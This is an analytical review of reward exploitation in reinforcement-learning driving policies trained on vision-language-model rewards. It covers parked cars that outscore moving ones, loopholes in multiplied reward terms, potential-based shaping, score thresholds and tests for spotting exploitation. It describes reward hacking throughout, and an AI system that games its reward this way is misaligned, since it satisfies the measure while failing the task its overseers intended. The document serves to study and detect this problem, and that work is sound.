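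If imagined danger often leads the reward to favour low speeds on clear roads, the car should also crawl and get stuck more often. It did drive more slowly, but it got stuck or left its lane about as often as before, and it crashed more often and harder. That looks more like a policy that hasn't learned to drive well than one that has learned to be timid. Either delayed labels or conflicting rewards could cause this.

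The drop may also be smaller than it looks. If each gated policy drove the ten routes once, the reported averages and spreads fit success rates of 40%, 60% and 70%, and collision rates of 0%, 10% and 50%. In that case, the success rate without the gate was only ten percentage points below the lowest gated one, and one gated run had the same collision rate as the ungated run.

### Weaker descriptions and missed pedestrians

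Those three gated runs are useful for judging the paper's other comparisons, because most of those also rest on one run per variant. Larger versions of Qwen3-VL raised the success rate and cut the collision rate, from 30% with 2 billion parameters to 18% with 8 billion. Huang and colleagues argue that the smallest model writes less reliable descriptions, which lead to less safe driving, and that going above 4 billion parameters adds little because choosing from a short list is easy.

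This is plausible, and all the measures point the same way. But the success rates of the smallest and largest versions, 43% and 60%, both fall within the range of the three runs with the 4-billion-parameter model. The comparison also leaves out how often each model chose the wrong description. The simulator has the position of every pedestrian and cyclist, so a program could check many of the choices.

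In another variant, the researchers computed the dynamic reward from the overhead map instead of the front camera. Success fell to 43% and collisions rose to 31%. They explain that Qwen3-VL tended to choose less informative descriptions, such as "A pedestrian is directly ahead on the road" instead of "A pedestrian is crossing the road ahead." This explanation covers every step from poorer judgement to worse driving, but the evidence again comes from a single run, and CLIP also had to score a different kind of picture, which may have affected the result.

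Robotics research has found that the same base model is consistently too optimistic. *VLAW* (2026) used a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B to judge from 16 video frames whether a robot had completed its task. When asked for a plain yes or no, the model approved a number of failed attempts. *VLAW* reduced these false positives by accepting a "yes" only when the model gave it a probability above 80%, and checked this rule against 40 attempts labelled by hand. *DriveVLM-RL* passes on only the chosen sentence, so a low-probability choice affects the reward as much as a high-probability one.

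Some errors happen before Qwen3-VL receives a picture. If the object detector mistakes a fire hydrant for a person, Qwen3-VL can still describe the road as clear, but if the detector misses a pedestrian, nothing later in the process corrects the mistake.

Across four recorded episodes, the detector that Huang and colleagues chose made 850 detections of people, cyclists and other objects that open the gate, while the largest version made 971. The difference of 121 isn't a count of missed people, because some of the extra detections may be false and several can come from the same frame. The researchers compared the detectors on recorded frames and didn't train a policy with each one, so the effect of any misses on driving remains unknown.

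## Can a driving policy exploit the reward?

A driving policy can exploit the reward, at least when the reward is simple. Several policies trained only on CLIP similarity stood still in CARLA, and for at least one of them, standing still scored very well under the reward. When researchers added a bonus for speed, the car moved but crashed in most training episodes. The combined reward in *VLM-RL* removes the most obvious loophole, but it still gives a car that has stopped behind an obstacle little reason to move again.

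### Telling exploitation from other failures

A policy can drive badly without exploiting its reward. It may have failed to learn, or the reward may leave something out. The total reward the policy earns helps distinguish these two cases.

| | Reward earned | Driving | Likely effect of more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | As high as a good driver's, or higher | Fails at the task | More of the same behaviour |
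| Failure to learn | Low | Fails at the task | Possible improvement |
| Omission | High | Good, except for what the reward leaves out | No reason to improve on the missing point |

This test requires a reference driver that does the task, such as CARLA's autopilot. You run the reference driver and the trained policy on the same routes and score both with the training reward. If the policy never arrives but earns as much reward as the reference driver, the reward is flawed. Knox and colleagues used the same idea when they compared a parked car with one that crashes halfway.

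The CARLA policies that sat through green lights to be rewarded for waiting at the next red one were clearly exploiting the reward. The *VLM-RL* policy's collisions with cyclists look more like the result of an omission in the reward, because the policy gained nothing extra by hitting them. The two problems can overlap, as with *LORD*, whose reward omits progress and can therefore be exploited by parking.

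Doroudian and Taghavifar cite a 1998 example in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle rode in a circle to stay upright instead of heading for its goal. Their own PPO policy often ran out of time after they added CLIP's bonus, but this is a less convincing example of reward exploitation because the policy frequently didn't follow CLIP's suggestions and so missed the bonus.

### Cars that stand still

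In both CARLA studies, Huang and colleagues trained policies on four rewards that use CLIP similarity without vehicle measurements. None of these policies reached a destination in the Town 2 tests. The table shows their average speeds in km/h.

| Reward | First study, training | First study, tests | 2026 re-test, training | 2026 re-test, tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-SR | 0.31 | 0.53 | 1.49 | 0.06 |
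| RoboCLIP | 0.47 | 0.44 | 11.05 | 0.13 |
| VLM-RM | 0.15 | 0.20 | 10.86 | 0.08 |
| *LORD* | 0.08 | 0.17 | 15.77 | 0.36 |

In the first study's tests, the *LORD* policy drove 45 metres, while the *VLM-RL* policy drove 2,028. *LORD* had a low collision rate in training, 0.095 per episode, mostly because it drove so little. Per kilometre driven, *LORD* had about 19 episodes with a collision and *VLM-RL* had 0.4.

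Huang and colleagues attribute these results to the difference between a robot's definite goals and the changing aims of good driving. That difference alone would only have kept the agents from learning, so it does not fully explain the results.

The re-test is harder to interpret because three of the four policies moved at a reasonable speed in training and then stood still in the tests. Huang and colleagues write that the *LORD* agent learned to avoid collisions by suppressing movement, but it averaged 15.77 km/h in training. At that speed, the 111 metres it covered per episode would take about 25 seconds. An episode in which the car gets stuck lasts at least 90 seconds, and only 6% of episodes contained a collision. Either many episodes ended because the car left its lane, or the average speed and the distance were calculated from different data. Leaving the lane ends the episode and stops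 any further reward, so it wouldn't be a way to exploit *LORD*.

There is also a simpler explanation for why the cars stood still in tests. A policy's actions are partly random during training, while tests commonly use its average action. If a policy has learned nothing, its average action may be close to zero, which means neither throttle nor brake. Such a car would move erratically in training and stand still in tests, as in the re-test. The first study is better evidence that the policies learned to stand still, because its cars hardly moved in training either.

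### Why standing still can be the best choice

*LORD*'s reward works largely as a constant reward for surviving. Assume that it is always 0.80 per step and that the discount factor is 0.99. A car that never crashes then has a return of

0.80 / (1 − 0.99) = 80

If a car crashes with probability p at each step and a crash ends the episode, each later reward counts only if the car has survived until then. The return is

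0.80 / (1 − 0.99 × (1 − p))

With a crash risk of 1% per step, the moving car earns a reward of about 40. The parked car earns twice as much, even though the moving car might reach its destination.

| Crash risk per step | Average time to a crash, at ten steps a second | Return from driving | Reward per step needed to match standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 seconds | 40 | 1.59 |
| 0.1% | 100 seconds | 73 | 0.88 |
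| 0.01% | 17 minutes | 79 | 0.81 |
| 0 | – | 80 | 0.80 |

The rule that ends an episode after 90 seconds below 1 km/h hardly changes this calculation. At ten steps a second, 90 seconds is 900 steps, and a reward 900 steps away counts about 0.01% as much as the same reward now. The rule lowers the value of standing still only from 80 to 79.99. A moving car that earns the same reward per step would have to crash less than once in 23 hours of driving to do better. *VLM-RL* gives a bonus of 1 for arriving, which is little more than the reward for one extra step of standing still. The car can also restart the 90-second clock by briefly exceeding 1 km/h.

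The last column of the table shows when CLIP's scores could make a difference. At a crash risk of 1%, driving would need a reward of 1.59 per step, far more than CLIP is likely to give. At 0.01%, it would need only 0.81, so driving would be the better choice if the moving car's pictures looked slightly less like a collision.

The incentive to stand still is therefore strongest early in training, when the policy still crashes often. A policy that stands still at that stage gets little of the practice that would make its driving safer. It is partly exploiting the reward and partly failing to learn, because standing still brings more reward than driving badly, but driving very well might bring slightly more.

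The same reward worked in highway-env because the car couldn't stop there. Ye and colleagues let the policy choose among target speeds from 20 to 40, apparently in metres per second. In the training traffic, the policy with a constant survival reward covered 610 metres in 30 steps, or 20.3 metres per step, which is almost the slowest speed available if each step lasts a second. The three *LORD* versions averaged between 21 and 23 metres per step, so they were also close to the minimum.

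Huang and colleagues attribute *LORD*'s collapse in CARLA to continuous control and more realistic images. Those probably made learning harder, but the freedom to stop may have been enough to cause the collapse on its own. *LORD*'s original results already show a preference for driving slowly, and the minimum speed in those experiments kept the policy from stopping altogether.

TIRL, a hand-written reward that only punishes collisions, also led to standing still, so the problem isn't specific to VLM rewards. Huang and colleagues call this a local optimum, meaning the best choice among similar behaviours. But no behaviour can earn more than 0 under TIRL, so a parked car that nobody hits scores as well as a perfect driver.

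A stationary car is harder to explain under VLM-SR, which uses a pass-or-fail reward. If an image of a quiet street passes the threshold, a parked car can collect a reward of 1 at every step. If no image passes, the reward is always 0 and the policy has nothing to learn from. The car may stand still in both cases, and only its total reward would show which had occurred.

### A bonus for speed

In the first CARLA study, adding a speed reward to *LORD* raised the car's average training speed from 0.08 to 18.1 km/h and its distance per episode from 5 to 817 metres. The collision rate also rose, to 0.92, the highest of all the methods.

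The policy drove poorly, but it still reached 67% of its destinations in the tests. In training, it had about 1.1 episodes with a collision per kilometre, similar to Revolve (1.1) and ChatScene-SAC (1.2) but about three times the rate of *VLM-RL*. Its average collision speed in the tests, 2.80 km/h, was the highest in the comparison.

The discount factor helps explain how a policy can crash so often and still earn a high reward. The car went about 1,954 steps between collisions. If the reward per step is steady, the discount factor is 0.99, and there is no separate crash penalty, crashes at that rate reduce the return by only about 5%. *VLM-RL*'s policy went about 5,920 steps between collisions, so its crashes would reduce the return by 1.6%.

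A threefold difference in crash rate therefore changes the return by about three percentage points. If driving faster raised the reward per step by 10%, the policy would earn a higher return by driving faster, even if it then crashed three times as often.

A speed bonus doesn't always have this effect. When Ye and colleagues added one to the text version of *LORD*, the policy succeeded in 11 of 17 drives in the densest highway traffic, compared with 10 without it, and covered 716 metres instead of 493.

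Ye and colleagues' results also show how a score that includes speed can rank the worse driver higher. They graded all policies with GRAD's hand-written reward for survival and speed. In the middle traffic setting, the image-based policy trained on the safe-driving sentence scored 10.0 but succeeded in only 8 of 17 drives. The one trained on the collision sentence scored 9.1 and succeeded in 15. They suggest that the higher-scoring policy had learned to accelerate without learning to avoid collisions.

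### Removing the vehicle terms

In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang and colleagues trained one policy on the VLM score alone, without the terms for speed tracking, lane position, heading and stability. They report that the agent can earn high safety scores by staying nearly still, a failure they call "defensive stagnation", but the test results don't fit that description well.

| | Without vehicle terms (one run) | *VLM-RL* (three runs) | Full *DriveVLM-RL* (three runs) |
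|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 14.02 km/h | 14.38 km/h | 14.54 km/h |
| Reached destination | 40% | 40% | 57% |
| Collided | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Stuck or out of lane | 50% | 50% | 23% |
| Distance | 132 m | 138 m | 187 m |
| Collision speed | 9.46 km/h | 10.09 km/h | 1.75 km/h |

The policy without vehicle terms drove only 0.5 km/h slower than the full system, but half of its drives ended with neither an arrival nor a collision. If the car had stood still throughout those drives, it would have had to average 28 km/h in the others, which is faster than the average speed of any policy in the study.

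Many cars probably left their lanes, since the researchers had removed the terms that reward staying in them. The average speed and distance also suggest this, though only roughly. At 14 km/h, a car covers 132 metres in about 34 seconds, while any drive that ends because the car is stuck lasts more than 90 seconds. Some cars may still have driven for a while and then stopped.

The *VLM-RL* column is another reason for doubt. That policy was trained with all the vehicle terms, yet its results are almost identical, so whatever went wrong in half of the drives can happen without removing the terms.

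The reward formula doesn't clearly predict stagnation either. *LORD* adds about 0.80 at every step, but this policy's reward subtracts one similarity from another, so it is close to zero and can be positive or negative. If it is +0.01 per step, surviving indefinitely is worth +1, which makes standing still attractive. If it is −0.01 per step, surviving indefinitely is worth −1, and the policy does better by ending the episode quickly, for instance by leaving the lane.

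In the paper's examples, the bird's-eye part of the score was slightly negative when a cyclist was ahead in CARLA and positive on a clear real road. Huang and colleagues describe the VLM score as this policy's only reward, so there was apparently no collision penalty. With a negative score, an early crash could then give the policy a higher total reward than a long, careful drive.

Recording how each drive ended and how long the car stood still would show whether the policy stagnated. Ruling out a chance result would take several training runs.

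### What loopholes does the combined reward leave?

Huang and colleagues argue that multiplying the terms guards against reward hacking. It does prevent a car from earning reward through the simplest form of parking. When CLIP scores the road as clear, the target speed is the top speed, so a stationary car earns 0.

However, in a scene that CLIP scores as dangerous, the target is zero and a stationary car can earn the full reward. Stopping is correct in a queue, but if the vehicle ahead has broken down, waiting behind it earns as much per step as driving perfectly on an open road. With a discount factor of 0.99, the 90-second rule again barely reduces the return from waiting.

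Overtaking would reduce the car's reward for lane position and might end the episode, because the car must stay within 3 metres of the centre line. If the simulator measures from the original lane, a full move into a neighbouring lane 3.5 metres wide would exceed that limit. The waiting car would then be exploiting a reward and rules that leave it no good alternative.

Half of *VLM-RL*'s drives in mixed traffic ended with the car stuck or out of its lane. This is consistent with this loophole but doesn't confirm it, because the published figures combine the two outcomes.

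Scores between clear and dangerous create a milder version of the problem. If CLIP's rescaled score is one third, the target is a third of top speed, and a stationary car earns 0.67 per step. Its return is 67, compared with 50 for a car that drives exactly at the target speed with a 1% crash risk per step. At this crash risk, standing still has the higher return whenever the rescaled score is below about one half. At a crash risk of 0.1%, that threshold falls to about 0.09.

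A CLIP model that rates ordinary streets as fairly dangerous could therefore train a policy to stop the car before it learns to drive. That would fit the ViT-H-14 policy, which crawled, but not the policy trained with the smallest CLIP model, which covered a normal distance even though that model's score stayed near one third in the published example.

A policy might also exploit its influence over the images that CLIP scores, since it chooses where the car goes. For instance, it could stay far behind other traffic to keep cars out of the image and make the road look clear. This would directly increase the reward in *LORD*, and also in *DriveMind*, where the contrast score is a separate part of the reward.

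Seeking out clear views doesn't directly increase the combined reward, because CLIP's score only sets the target speed. A car that matches its target gets the same reward whether the road looks clear or dangerous. A policy benefits more from a target that is easy to hold, and zero is the easiest. Checking for policies that seek out clear views could therefore miss the likelier problem, which is a car that finds a dangerous-looking view and stays there.

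The proofs in the two papers don't rule out reward exploitation. Huang and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, training with the combined reward converges to a local optimum. The corresponding theorem in *DriveVLM-RL* bounds how much an update can reduce the return. Both results concern the reward the policy collects, so a policy that exploits it can satisfy both.

The most direct evidence would be a plot of the VLM reward alongside arrivals and collisions during training. If the reward kept rising while driving got worse, the policy would be exploiting it. The training curves in *DriveVLM-RL* can't show this because they cover collisions, speed, completed routes and distance, but not the reward. Doroudian and Taghavifar's curves can't show it either, because they cover the reward and episode length, while success and collisions were measured only after training.

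### False positives and too much training

Robotics gives us reason to expect problems even with a fairly accurate model, because a policy can learn to find and repeat failures that the model wrongly rewards (false positives). The policy has no such incentive to repeat successes that the model fails to recognise.

Suppose a robot can fail at a task in 20 equally common ways, and the model wrongly labels one of them a success. Before training, the model approves 5% of failures. If the policy produces the mislabeled failure during training, and it is easier to achieve than the real task, the policy will repeat it, and the model will approve nearly every failure. The error rate measured before training is therefore a poor predictor of the rate afterwards.

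Such mistakes occur in practice, as shown by the Atari agents rewarded for falling off cliffs and the failed robot attempts that Qwen3-VL approved. One possible cause is that unmodified VLMs struggle with fine detail, for which Huang and colleagues cite *FuRL*, a 2024 robotics paper by Fu and colleagues. To such a VLM, a gripper just beside a handle may look much like one holding it. *FuRL* adapts the VLM's vectors to the task.

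More training gives the policy more chances to find a mistake in the reward. If one behaviour in 1,000 is useless but gets the highest score, a policy that tries ten behaviours at random has a 1% chance of finding it. With 1,000 tries, the chance is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. The reward hasn't changed, but it has become a worse guide because the policy has searched harder, which is called over-optimisation.

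In driving, the clearest case of possible reward exploitation is *Gen-Drive*'s planner, whose benchmark score fell below its starting value when training went on too long. To confirm that the planner was exploiting the learned reward, *Gen-Drive* would have to show that this reward was still rising while the benchmark score fell. If both fell, unstable training would be a better explanation.

The CARLA results show no such reversal for the combined reward. *VLM-RL*'s collision rate kept falling in the second half of its million training steps, while completed routes and distance kept rising. At ten steps a second, a million steps is about 28 hours of driving, so a much longer run could turn out differently. The tests couldn't detect a late decline because Huang and colleagues tested the best saved version from each run, which may not be the last.

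## How can exploitation be limited and detected?

Potential-based shaping is the only remedy here that guarantees that a VLM's mistakes don't change the best policy. It rewards changes in the VLM's score instead of the score itself, but someone must first write a base reward that already ranks good driving above bad. The other remedies remove some wrong rewards or give the policy less time to find them, but exploitation remains possible.

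| Remedy | What it guarantees | Main cost | Where researchers tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | The best policy stays the same | The VLM can't add a preference of its own | Robot arms |
| Multiplying reward factors | A factor of 0 cancels that step's reward | A wrong VLM score can cancel it too | CARLA |
| Thresholding scores | Most correct behaviour still passes | Fewer rewards to learn from | Games, and a simpler version in CARLA |
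| No reward where models disagree | Nothing about errors the models share | Several models to train and run | Image generation |
| Adapting the VLM | Nothing | Demonstrations or reliable labels | Robot arms, and CARLA for action advice |
| Stopping early | Nothing | An independent measure of driving | nuPlan |

### Rewarding changes in the score

Let Φ(s), the potential, be the VLM's score for state s. Potential-based shaping adds this term to the base reward when the car moves from state s to state s′:

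F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted sum of these terms is

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every score between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the potential of the final state is 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That term is fixed before the policy acts, so it shifts every policy's return by the same amount and does not change how the policies rank.

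Suppose a VLM wrongly gives a dangerous gap in traffic a score of 0.9, and the discount factor is 0.99:

| Step | Score before | Score after | Shaping reward | Discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | +0.691 | +0.691 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.405 | −0.401 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 (end) | −0.500 | −0.490 |

The car gains 0.69 by entering the gap but loses it afterwards. Its total is −0.2, the same as for a car that never went near the gap. Parking also loses its advantage. Under *LORD*'s nearly constant reward of 0.80, a parked car had a return of 80. With 0.80 as a potential, its shaping return is −0.80, the same as for any car that starts from the same scene.

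Ng, Harada and Russell proved this result in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), and showed that any other added reward may change the best policy without further assumptions about the task. *PixL2R* (2020) already used the match between a description and an agent's behaviour as a potential.

The guarantee can fail if a final state has a nonzero potential or if the shaping term and the return use different discount factors. For example, if a crash scene kept a potential of 0.8, a policy that crashed at once would keep almost all of that 0.8, while one that drove on indefinitely would keep none. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *World Potential Model*, deliberately used a steeper discount, γρ, for the return in text-based household and science tasks. A score k steps ahead then keeps a weight of γᵏ(1 − ρ)ρᵏ⁻¹, which is zero only when ρ = 1. Their agents succeeded more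 often than agents trained on outcomes alone, but the guarantee no longer applied.

### What a wrong potential does in practice

The guarantee concerns the best possible policy, and a policy trained for a million steps may be far from that. A wrong potential can still slow learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as using the potential as the agent's initial estimate of future reward. A wrong potential from the VLM therefore gives the agent a bad initial estimate, which experience can correct.

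*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) tests potential-based reward shaping on seven simulated robot-arm tasks. A small VLM compared pairs of images, much as in Wang and colleagues' method, and a network trained on its choices supplied the potential. The base reward was 1 per step once the object was in place. Shaping improved on the base reward in every task, though only slightly in the two where the VLM's labels were no better than chance.

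Adding the learned reward directly worked about as well as shaping in two tasks but led to worse policies in three others. Label accuracy doesn't explain the difference, since the VLM was right on 55% of comparisons in the window-opening task, where the direct reward helped, and on 70% in the stove-burner task, where it did harm.

In a harsher test, Müller and Kudenko replaced the VLM with a labeller whose accuracy they could set. Even with every label wrong, the robot still learned to open a door, and over 20 runs it did better on average than with the base reward alone. They suggest that the reward shaping made the robot explore more.

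The base reward fully describes success in these tasks, but driving has no such simple reward. Suppose the base reward rewards arriving and punishes collisions but ignores how closely the car passes a cyclist. Passing at 30 centimetres without contact then gets the same reward as passing at 1.5 metres, and no potential can change that. A potential can help the policy learn sooner to slow for a pedestrian it would otherwise hit, because the base reward already punishes the crash. It can't teach considerate driving that the base reward leaves out, which is much of what researchers wanted from a VLM.

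### Why the combined rewards lack the guarantee

In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang and colleagues multiply terms for speed tracking, centring, heading and stability, and call the product a "shaping reward". But the policy receives the whole product at every step, not the change in it, so a car that holds the product at 0.9 collects a return of about 90. *VLM-RL* also adds its product to the task reward at every step.

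Both systems would need a better base reward before these products could be turned into potentials. *VLM-RL*'s published formula would be left with only the bonus for success, so crashing and parking would both earn 0. *DriveVLM-RL* would be left with only the collision penalty, so parking would earn the same reward as perfect driving, as it does under TIRL.

Unprotected shaping is common in driving research. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed. They examined eight of the 13 closely, and none separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe. One of the eight teams had noticed that its cars took poor lines through bends because the reward favoured the centre of the track. *VLM-RL*'s centring factor creates the same incentive.

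Knox and colleagues recommend defining the base reward and the shaping reward separately and reporting the return from each. They also describe temporary shaping, in which the collision penalty starts small and rises to its proper value as the policy improves. A designer could fade out a VLM reward in the same way. Once its weight reaches 0, the best policy is again the one that maximizes the base reward, although a policy that has already learned to park may not unlearn this behavior.

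### What multiplication prevents

Huang and colleagues multiply the factors to rule out trade-offs between them, but this works only when a factor reaches 0. If the centring factor drops from 1 to 0.8 while the speed-tracking factor rises from 0.75 to 0.94, the product stays at about 0.75. The policy can still trade lane position for speed, though at a different rate than in a weighted sum.

A zero also cancels the reward for only that step. A car that scores 0 for ten steps and then returns to normal loses ten steps of reward, but its total can still be higher if the manoeuvre earns more than that later.

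The larger gap opens when the VLM score itself is wrong, because that score sets the target speed. Take a top speed of 30 km/h and perfect lane-keeping:

| Scene | Rescaled VLM score | Reward at 30 km/h | Reward when stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child in the road, judged clear | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clear road, judged dangerous | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the car that stops for the child gets a product of 0. The zero was meant to penalize unsafe driving, but here it penalizes the safe response, and good lane-keeping can't offset it. An equally weighted sum of the four factors would give the stopped car 0.75 and the moving car 1. That ranking is also wrong, but the margin is smaller, so a separate safety term could more easily reverse it.

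Capping the VLM's target speed at a safe speed calculated from the simulator's exact positions would be a better repair than adding a fifth factor for distance to the child. The cap would protect against danger the VLM misses, but the VLM could still lower the target, so a false alarm would still reward the car for standing still. The fifth factor wouldn't fix the product because the distance factor could be 0 at full speed and speed tracking would still be 0 at a standstill, so the highest reward might lie at some speed in between.

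### Withholding doubtful rewards

Another approach is to reward only scores that are high enough to trust. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* sets the threshold using examples of agents that had correctly followed an instruction, so that at least a chosen share of the examples, say 90%, would pass. The agent receives a reward of 1 the first time its score passes, and nothing for passing again.

The 90% figure holds only if later behaviour resembles the examples, and it does not limit how much wrong behaviour passes. The full method, BiMI, therefore also reduces the reward by the share of recent steps on which the score passed. For example, an instruction that seems fulfilled on 80% of recent steps earns 0.2 instead of 1.

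| Training reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No VLM | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| VLM score | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| VLM score with threshold | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Bonus for novelty, no VLM | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| BiMI and novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

The threshold turned a harmful reward into a useful one in Minigrid. In Crafter, every version with a VLM did worse than training without one, so filtering doesn't make a VLM reward safe to add in every environment.

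VLM-SR, whose cars stood still in CARLA, uses a cruder threshold and rewards every step that passes it. Giving the reward only once would remove the incentive to wait, but few of the things a driving policy should be rewarded for are single events. Arriving and completing an overtaking manoeuvre are, but a car has to keep a safe distance for the whole drive.

Disagreement between reward models is another sign that a score is uncertain. *Policy Optimized Text-to-Image Pipeline Design* (2025) describes several reward models, each trained on a different part of the data. The reward is their average score if the standard deviation is below a limit, and 0 otherwise. With a limit of 0.2, scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 give a reward of 0.6, while scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 have the same average but give a reward of 0.

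This method comes from image generation, and a driving version would need a carefully chosen fallback reward. If the reward is a contrast score that is usually negative, a fallback of 0 would reward the policy for reaching states where the models disagree. The models can also agree and be wrong, for example about pedestrians if every model receives only *VLM-RL*'s two sentences about cars. Calculating time to collision would be a more useful check than adding another CLIP model because it fails for different reasons.

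### Correcting the VLM

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, correct the VLM's instructions before training begins. They cut three to ten demonstrations of a robot task into clips, with a label for whether the task is complete at the end of each clip. A second VLM then rewrites the instruction, and the program keeps a new version if it improves

correctly rejected share + 0.01 × correctly accepted share

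The small weight makes false successes matter far more than missed successes. It also means the search can get stuck on an instruction that rejects everything, since that scores 1 out of a possible 1.01. The method therefore repeats the search from different starting points and keeps the best result. Policies trained with the new instructions did better than those trained with other VLM rewards, and the method also worked on a real robot.

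However, demonstrations show the task done properly or not yet finished, but they probably do not show the odd behaviour that a policy learns when trained to maximise reward. Detecting that behaviour requires examples from the policy itself.

*COVR* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a VLM on the policy's own drives in CARLA, but the VLM suggests steering and acceleration rather than supplying the reward. Training pulls the policy towards these suggestions. The reward comes from the simulator, and it is also used to select which drives the VLM learns from, with more weight on those that earned more.

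*COVR*'s policy averaged an episode reward of 248 on a highway, compared with 227 for the best method without a VLM. The averages were 235 and 212 when pedestrians stepped out from behind parked vehicles. *COVR*'s standard deviations were 81 and 89, so these leads are weak evidence that its policy is better. Choosing the fine-tuning drives at random cut the highway result to 144, which suggests that careful selection matters.

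*COVR* can select good drives because it has a reward that doesn't come from the VLM. If the VLM supplied the reward, the same loop would select drives the VLM had overrated and train the VLM to keep overrating them. Retraining a reward model therefore requires new labels for the policy's drives, either from people or from the simulator's records of collisions and near misses.

### Stopping in time

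Stopping training early helped *Gen-Drive*'s planner, but this method requires a measure of good driving that training doesn't use, one set of routes for choosing when to stop, and another for reporting the result. It can't help if the policy exploits the reward from the start, for example by learning to park before it learns to drive, because there is then no good early version to keep.

### Checks that can reveal exploitation

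**A grader that played no part in training can reveal exploitation.** Gumbsch and colleagues plotted the VLM's reward beside true success while a robot learned to assemble a nut. The reward rose while success stayed at 0 in all five runs. A similar plot for driving would show the training reward beside arrivals and collisions at regular intervals. Some driving studies report only the independent scores. *Gen-Drive* trained its planner on a learned reward and tested it with rule-based scores, as did Chen and colleagues. A second VLM would be a weaker grader than the simulator's records because it may share the first one's errors.

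**Reporting collisions and progress side by side can help detect exploitation.** *DriveVLM-RL* reports both in its training results, which also show why a single ratio isn't enough. The last column below divides the collision rate by the average distance.

| Reward | Episodes with a collision | Distance per episode | Collisions per km, as published | Collisions per km, from the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
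| VLM-SR | 2% | 53 m | 42.7 | 0.45 |
| *VLM-RL* | 41% | 807 m | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| *DriveVLM-RL* | 19% | 1,347 m | 1.61 | 0.14 |
| Revolve-auto | 93% | 1,284 m | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The two ways of calculating collisions per kilometre rank VLM-SR and *VLM-RL* differently. The published figures may be averaged over separate episodes, in which case a crash within the first few metres counts very heavily. Under the other calculation, VLM-SR looks slightly safer than *VLM-RL*, but the distance column shows that its car barely moves, whichever method is used.

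**Reviewers can look for loopholes in the drives with the highest reward.** Suppose 10 of 1,000 drives use a loophole that earns more reward than driving properly. A random sample of 20 has about an 18% chance of including at least one of them, while the 20 highest-scoring drives include all ten. Knox and colleagues suggest that when a reviewer finds something odd, they calculate the return for that drive and for a copy in which only the bad behaviour is different. For example, if a car waits behind a broken-down van, the copy would have it pass when the next lane is free. If waiting earns more, the reward probably has a loophole.

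**Build scenes in which the score and true safety should come apart.** The *Dark Side* team did this for its games by reversing recordings, negating instructions, swapping the order of two tasks and cutting off the second one. The scorer still gave high marks to behaviour that no longer matched the instruction. CARLA would allow similar pairs for driving:

| Safer scene | More dangerous scene | What the pair tests |
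|---|---|---|
| The car ahead moves at the same speed | The car ahead is stationary, at the same distance | Closing speed |
| A pedestrian walks along the kerb | The pedestrian steps off it | Intent |
| Two wrecked cars stand behind a barrier, with the lane clear | A child runs into an otherwise empty road | Whether the score follows the words or the danger |
| The car is in its lane on an empty road | The car has left the same empty road | Dangers the sentences leave out |

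A tester would first check whether the VLM gives the more dangerous of two scenes a lower score, and then let the trained policy drive in both. The second step matters because the policy may have learned from crashes to brake even though the VLM's score was wrong. It may also fail to respond to a correct score, especially if its own input lacks information that the VLM had.
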